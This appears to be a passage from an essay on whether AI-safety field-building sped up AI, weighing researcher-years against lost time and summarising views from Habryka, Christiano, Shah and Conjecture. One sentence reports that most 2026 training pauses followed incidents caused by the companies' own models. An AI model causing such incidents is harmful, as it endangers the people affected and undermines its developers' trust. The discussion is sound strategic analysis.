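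This matters because most of the work in the example comes at the end. Suppose that without field-building, the field has only a tenth as many people until the end of 2025, then grows quickly in response to AI. It also has an extra year because nobody sped AI up. If it reaches 83% of its size in the original example from 2026 to 2030, it does as much work as the field that started early but lost its last year because its growth followed the calendar. If the speed-up was five years, the field without early recruitment needs to reach only 19%. Early recruits can therefore be most of the field for a decade without making up for the lost time, if others would have joined before the end.

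### How payback, late value and automation change the figures

If slower progress later returns half of the lost time and the field grows with the calendar, the factor needed falls from 1.4 to about 1.2 for a one-year speed-up, and from 5.8 to 2.4 for a five-year one. If the field instead grows with AI, and the half-year returned after a one-year speed-up comes at the last stage, when 12,800 people are working, the speed-up adds 6,300 researcher-years even if field-building recruited nobody.

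If a researcher-year at the last three stages of AI counts as much as ten earlier ones, the factor for a one-year speed-up stays at about 1.4 when the field grows with the calendar, because the speed-up makes the field 29% smaller at early and late stages alike. When the field grows with AI, the same weighting lowers the factor from 1.002 to 1.0003, because the lost year is then an even smaller part of the total.

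Automated research changes the answer only if the speed-up changes how much of it gets done. Suppose AI systems also do 25,000 researcher-years of alignment work in the last six months, as in the example with 50,000 AI researchers. If the speed-up doesn't change the length of that period, field-building still has to replace the same 12,800 human researcher-years, and the factor stays at 1.4. If the speed-up shortens the period by one month, the factor rises to about 1.6, and if it lengthens the period by one month, the factor falls to 1.3.

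Extra competitors could matter more than any of this. In the simple model of lead time, having five companies instead of two cuts how long the leader can wait by four months. If AIs would have been doing alignment research throughout those months, the loss is about 16,700 researcher-years, more than the calendar-driven loss from the one-year speed-up. But the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have replaced other competitors instead of adding to them, as in the story about the quiet world.

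### What headcounts leave out

Some of the people field-building brought in may have done little to prepare for transformative AI. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, someone guessed that 10–20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment seem legitimate. Habryka thought the share was higher and included all of DeepMind's safety work. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, called that "pretty wild", but he agreed that a good part of his own work was meant to persuade others and thought it worth doing.

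Another reader suspected that the disagreement came partly from counting different people, for example by including or excluding Anthropic's capabilities researchers. If a fifth of the people added by field-building contributed nothing, the factor needed to offset a one-year calendar-driven loss would rise from 1.4 to about 1.5. Shah's defence suggests this assumption is too harsh, because persuading other researchers can also make the field grow.

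Headcounts also leave out how the movement framed the problem, which may be its most valuable product. The person who helped revive LessWrong said that before the revival it had become hard to consider that OpenAI might be bad for the world, or that alignment might not solve itself. This person did not think they could have thought clearly about the situation without people writing to each other on the site. A field of 1,000 people working on the wrong problem could be worth less than 100 working on the right one, and recruiting more people would not fix that.

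The count also omits the benefit of having safety-minded laboratories. The commenter who argued for less than 48 months thought the world would be even less concerned about safety without the movement. The movement had gained several leading laboratories that at least claimed to take the problem seriously, "for the price of a few years", and the commenter was not highly confident this was a bad deal.

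The training pauses of 2026 are some evidence of how those laboratories would use their position. A company with only two or three people working on safety, like xAI in Olson's count, might not have paused. But the pauses were short, and most followed incidents that the companies' own models had caused. Someone who thinks these companies also brought AI forward by several years would want much longer delays before judging the speed-up worthwhile.

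### The verdicts

Habryka wrote that he would feel better about a world in which none of the three laboratories existed. He worried that much current field-building, and much of his own work in recent years, was bad for the world. His colleague Ben Pace has since described the office as an investment in an ecosystem "we later came to regret investing in". Their regret was only partly about field-building speeding up AI. Both were also shaken by the collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major effective altruist donor, and both thought the community had become less honest. Despite this regret, they went on to run another venue for the community.

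One commenter disagreed with them completely and called their effect on the world positive and massive. The commenter had once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80% but had since lowered it to between 1 and 10% because alignment had come to seem easier. If people are likely to solve alignment anyway, lost time does less harm, but extra safety researchers also do less good. Optimism about alignment therefore does not by itself show that field-building did more good than harm.

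The participant who had helped to revive LessWrong would not trade the site's whole history, including its articulation of the alignment problem, for five more years. They said the trade might be right but was hardly obvious, and they still considered the chances of survival dire. In another discussion, someone guessed that Yudkowsky's field-building had more than offset his effect on timelines, and asked what extra time would be for if few people were working on the problem. That is a good question about an extra year in 2010, but it has less force for a year just before transformative AI if the subject would have attracted people by then anyway.

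Christiano's view that faster progress turned from good to harmful around GPT-3 makes DeepMind's early work and OpenAI's first language models easier to defend than ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI had sped AI up, and that this was a significant downside the company had not considered adequately. But he believed people on LessWrong considerably overestimated the harm done by August 2022, and he suspected the speed-up was not OpenAI's largest effect on the world.

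He guessed then that bringing AI forward by a year lowered the chance of survival by less than 1%. If the same rate applied to earlier years, a five-year speed-up would have lowered it by less than about 5%, and field-building would have been worth it if it reduced the risk by more than that. By his own reasoning, the rate should be lower for early years, since he thought they were worth much less. Someone who expects serial research to decide the outcome, as Soares does, would put the rate much higher.

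Christiano also compared the two effects for an alignment researcher choosing what to study. He first estimated that the harm from speeding up capabilities was 1–10% of the value of the safety work. He then noticed that he had treated safety research as only a tenth of everything that makes AI safer, but capabilities research as everything that makes AI arrive sooner. Correcting this and some other points lowered his estimate to about 1%. He thought researchers should still avoid advancing capabilities when they could do so with little sacrifice. But he guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety research by 30%, because researchers crowded into the remaining topics would each achieve less.

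That estimate is for research projects. It is weak evidence about founding or joining a company that trains the largest models, where speeding up capabilities is a large part of the work.

Conjecture argued that speeding up AGI is obviously bad for anyone who sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from it, so doing it anyway requires "a much higher bar of evidence" than a plausible argument. It compared speeding up AGI to stealing, which may sometimes be necessary but should not be excused lightly. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it. One group can also speed up AI without anyone else's consent, and if every alignment researcher considered their own contribution to the speed-up negligible, the contributions would add up.

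Shah doubted Conjecture's description of the incentives because it did not match his experience at Berkeley or DeepMind. He thought people should argue about how large the downsides and benefits were rather than who has the burden of proof. An OpenAI employee who had defended the higher standard then withdrew the strongest version of it, but still thought the lost time usually outweighed the benefit of closing an overhang.

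Conjecture's standard is easiest to apply to people who meant to speed AI up or knew that they would, such as those who decided to train larger models or release ChatGPT. Much of early field-building was writing about a danger and recruiting people to work on it. Early field-builders could not easily have known that some readers would respond by founding AGI companies. By 2023 that had happened several times, so people who built the field after that had a reason to expect it that the first field-builders lacked.
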